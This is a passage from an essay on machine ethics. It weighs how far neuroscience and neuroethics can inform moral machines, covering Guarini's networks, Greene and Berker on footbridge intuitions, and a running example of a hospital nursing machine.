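Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord had made a related plea in 2013, but they wanted machine ethicists to use data on how people think rather than on how neurons work. A machine that judges people needs concepts of a person, free will and moral agency, and philosophers don't agree on any of these. Bello and Bringsjord also doubted that a machine could always do what a general ethical theory requires and still explain itself in terms people understand. They proposed giving machines the concepts ordinary people use, and studying how those concepts depend on the way the human mind works.

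As a first step, Bello and Bringsjord modelled people's intuitions about the self and about who caused what. They took an existing program that represents what other people believe and added *psychological distance*, the idea that people think more abstractly about things remote from them. For example, someone who hears about a nurse's mistake last night may picture the label she misread, while someone who hears about a mistake ten years ago may think about what sort of person she was. The two may then blame her differently. Bello and Bringsjord thought this could explain much of the variation in people's answers, though they called their results initial.

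They have also worked in other ways. Bringsjord co-authored three of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues list, one of them with Bello, and all three use formal logic. In one, a military robot treats human orders as divine commands. Another, published four years after the plea, formalises the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when one may cause harm as a side effect of doing good.

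The moral neural networks in the survey take little from the brain, despite their name. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini used neural networks to explore *particularism*, the view that no general rule settles what is right, because whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the rest of the situation. He trained networks on cases that depended on the difference between acting and failing to act, then tested whether they could judge new cases.

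A simplified example shows why a network suits this view. Suppose a program only adds up points for keeping a patient's secret, and a promise to keep it is worth +3. The promise counts for +3 even if the patient got it by threatening the nurse. A network can have a unit in the middle that switches on only when there is both a promise and a threat, and that contributes −3. A promise made under threat then counts for nothing, while other promises still count for +3. Training can produce units like this from examples, so nobody has to think of the exception beforehand.

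The idea of simple connected units came from the brain in the 1940s, but much of what makes such networks useful came from elsewhere. *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) points out that brains are unlikely to use backpropagation in its exact form, although this is the standard way to train a network. This is not a problem for a particularist, because the argument for using a network is about how reasons combine.

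*Artificial Moral Cognition* (Howard and Muntean, 2017) builds on Guarini's work. Its agent relies on patterns it finds in data about human behavior, not on rules. The program also evolves the agent's networks by making many variants, keeping those that do best and varying them again. Howard and Muntean hope that the agent will develop stable dispositions, as people do when they acquire virtues, and they briefly try the idea on a lifeboat example. They compare artificial with human cognition, but the agent learns from human conduct, not from brain recordings. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no evaluation of the agent. Don Howard later supervised Schieman's dissertation on the field's neglect of neuroscience.

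### What neuroethics has to offer

Neuroethics could be useful to machine ethics even if knowledge about neurons is not, since much of neuroethics is philosophy. Farisco, Evers and Salles observe in *On the Contribution of Neuroethics to the Ethics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that neuroscientists and AI researchers have long worked together, while neuroethicists and AI ethicists seldom do. Their subject is AI ethics, which mostly guides the people who make, use and regulate AI, whereas machine ethics is about the machine's own decisions. Many of the same concepts come up in both.

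They complain that official guidelines on AI use words like "intelligence", "autonomy" and "consciousness" as though everyone agreed on their meaning. They recommend *fundamental neuroethics*, which adds to the two branches Roskies described. It examines the concepts that brain science and ethics share, and how facts about the brain could matter to ethics at all.

They suggest asking, in order, whether any such concept applies to AI, whether it is morally relevant, and whether it is morally valuable and what follows from that. For example, a manufacturer might tell a hospital that its nursing machine has empathy. The machine may have cognitive but not affective empathy, so the hospital should ask whether good care depends on sharing a patient's fear or only on noticing it and responding well. If sharing it matters, the hospital might keep the machine away from dying patients and use it to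 manage the medicine trolley.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on any discovery about the brain, and philosophers outside neuroethics ask the same kind of question. Floridi and Sanders, for example, spent most of their paper on what "agent" should mean. Farisco and colleagues accept that other approaches could help, but reply that neuroethicists have particular experience with consciousness, including the moral standing of people who lack it, and specifically aim to inform ethical decisions. They also have a working example in the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Philosophers there joined the scientific teams, interviewed researchers and wrote papers with them on questions such as what it means to "simulate brain activity".

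Salles and Farisco (2024), in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, develop the proposal under the name "responsible conceptualization". One of their examples is the term "digital twin", which Stanford uses for its planned model of the human brain. They object to the term because such models reproduce only a few chosen functions, while the public may imagine a complete replica. If so, people could worry about the feelings of a model that has no mind, or expect it to do things it can't.

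Some of the same researchers have since concentrated on consciousness. Farisco, Evers and others published a paper in 2026 on the science of consciousness, its ethics and its use in clinical care. The blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics also discusses how to tell whether an AI has feelings when its makers designed it to reflect human traits. This is especially hard with language models, because they learned to talk about feelings from people who have them.

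Machine ethicists still look mainly to disciplines other than neuroscience. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) sets out to bring moral philosophy and computer science together. He proposes a model of artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics and studies how limits on computing power restrict moral decisions. He also recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, starting from the human practices in which they will work. For the nursing machine, that would mean starting with how people on the ward treat confidences rather than with a scan of a nurse's brain.

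### Can a brain scan show that a verdict is wrong?

Some philosophers and scientists think neuroscience could help determine which moral verdicts a machine or a person ought to reach, in addition to supplying design ideas.

The standard objection is that facts about how things are don't settle how they ought to be. The Neuroethics Blog's *What Can Neuroscience Tell Us About Ethics?* calls this "Hume's Law" and notes that its scope is disputed, but that it seems to hold at least for strict proofs. The fact that most people's brains react strongly to the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge doesn't by itself prove that pushing him is wrong or that it is right. Either conclusion needs a further premise about how much such reactions should count.

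Greene (2003) accepts the distinction between "is" and "ought", but thinks that science can still give us reason to revise our moral views. He and Peter Singer argue that his findings discredit the intuition against pushing. One version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People refuse to push the man because they respond emotionally to harm that is close and personal.
2. Whether harm is close and personal makes no moral difference.
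3. So the refusal is a response to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So we should give the refusal no weight when we decide what is right.

The argument doesn't break Hume's Law, because the second premise is already a moral claim. If it works, it counts against the intuitions that typically support *deontological* theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. It would not undermine intuitions in favour of saving more lives.

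Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the argument would be just as strong or as weak without the brain scans. The first premise requires knowing only which features of a case people respond to, and researchers can find that out by changing the case and asking people again. The second premise comes from thinking about ethics.

Berker rejects an argument that would make the scans more important, namely that the refusal is unreliable simply because emotion produces it. He seems to be right, since horror at torture is also an emotion, and it responds to something that matters a great deal. Appealing to the refusal's evolutionary origins doesn't help much either, because evolution presumably also shaped our concern for other people's lives.

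He also doubts Greene's labels. Greene counts approval of diverting the trolley as typical of *consequentialism*, the view that only results matter, but nearly all deontologists also approve of diverting it. Showing that this verdict comes from careful reasoning would therefore not favour either theory over the other.

Berker does leave neuroscience an indirect role. Suppose the same pattern of brain activity occurred whenever people made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and whenever they had a particular moral intuition. That would be a reason to re-examine the intuition, though we would still have to work out what was wrong with it.

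Arguments of Greene's type can succeed when everyone accepts the moral premise. If researchers found that juries convict defendants of one race more readily on the same evidence, we would distrust those verdicts because we already agree that race shouldn't matter. The footbridge case is harder because people disagree about whether using your hands to kill someone matters. The research on juries would also be psychology, or even just statistics, rather than neuroscience. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) now bases his case on cognitive science "including some neuroscience", and so concedes part of Berker's point.

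In another argument, presented in a talk, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera. He described gut reactions as automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning as a manual mode, which is slow but flexible. Automatic settings depend on past experience, whether our own, our culture's or our ancestors'. We have no relevant experience of a really new problem, so a gut reaction to it could be right only by luck. Greene concludes that we should reason such problems through, and he thinks this favours certain forms of consequentialism.

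The advice to reason about new problems is good, but the step from there to consequentialism is doubtful. A deontologist can also reason slowly, for instance by asking what each person could reasonably object to. Greene has suggested that deontologists are inventing reasons for their gut reactions. Perhaps they are, but those reasons can still be good.

The camera argument is more useful to a builder if we leave out the consequentialism. What remains is the advice that a machine shouldn't rely on habits learned in training when a case is very different from those it trained on. A nursing machine that had learned about confidentiality only from adults should deliberate more when the patient is fourteen. This advice applies to any system that learns from experience, whether or not it works like a brain.

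Rueda (2021), in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner*, calls the larger hope behind these debates *neurofoundationalism*, the view that neuroscience can help provide the foundations for understanding morality. The term can mean that brain research explains how moral thought works, or that such research also has consequences for what we ought to do.

Rueda accepts a cautious form of the claim about explanation. Studies of injuries, scans, drugs and evolution have taught us something about moral thought. But social institutions help shape the brain's connections, and made-up dilemmas are a poor guide to everyday life. People have also learned to include strangers in their moral concern, sometimes to their own disadvantage, so our evolved limits aren't fixed. He mostly rejects the claim about what we ought to do, because discrediting an ethical theory would require moral reasons as well as facts about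 the brain. Citing Evers and others, he adds that supposedly descriptive brain research often relies on unstated assumptions about which findings should matter.

Neuroscience can still affect how we pursue the values we have. If a hospital wants its nurses to treat all patients fairly, it helps to know which irrelevant things influence how nurses treat patients. A ward could then change its routines, and the hospital could test its nursing machine for the same influences.

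### Should the machine share our faults?

Schieman thinks that a machine that copied human biology too closely would share our moral failings, which is his main reason for borrowing single functions. Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues similarly warn that, in AI generally, copying a feature of the brain without asking why it is there risks copying the brain's limits and biases too. Some features exist because of what cells can and can't do. Neurons signal in pulses, for example, but copper wire carries signals better than a cell membrane does, so a machine might not need the pulses.

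Ignoring the brain doesn't avoid the problem. An agent that learns from what people do, like Howard and Muntean's, will also learn from the bad things they do, and language models have picked up human biases from text. Matching majority opinion is no safeguard either. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a century and a half ago, large parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable.

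The best reason to keep some human likeness is that people must be able to predict and understand the machine. A patient needs a fair idea of what it will do with his secret before he tells it anything. Bello and Bringsjord used ordinary moral concepts partly for this reason. Yet only about a third of the machines in the 2020 survey, the earliest from 1994, gave any explanation of their output.

For foreseeable cases, though, a clear rule may do better than resemblance. If the machine tells every patient on arrival that it reports missed heart medicine to the doctor, it will be more predictable than most nurses. Resemblance matters more when no rule covers what happens, because people then tend to guess what others will do by imagining what they would do themselves. This works only if the others are enough like them, so a machine with very different moral reactions could alarm everyone on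 the ward even while behaving well.

But a machine can recognize a human bias without acting on it. The patient will probably blame the nursing machine more for telling the doctor than for keeping quiet, even if keeping quiet would put him in greater danger. A machine that predicted this could warn him before speaking to the doctor, explain its reasons, and give him the chance to tell the doctor himself.
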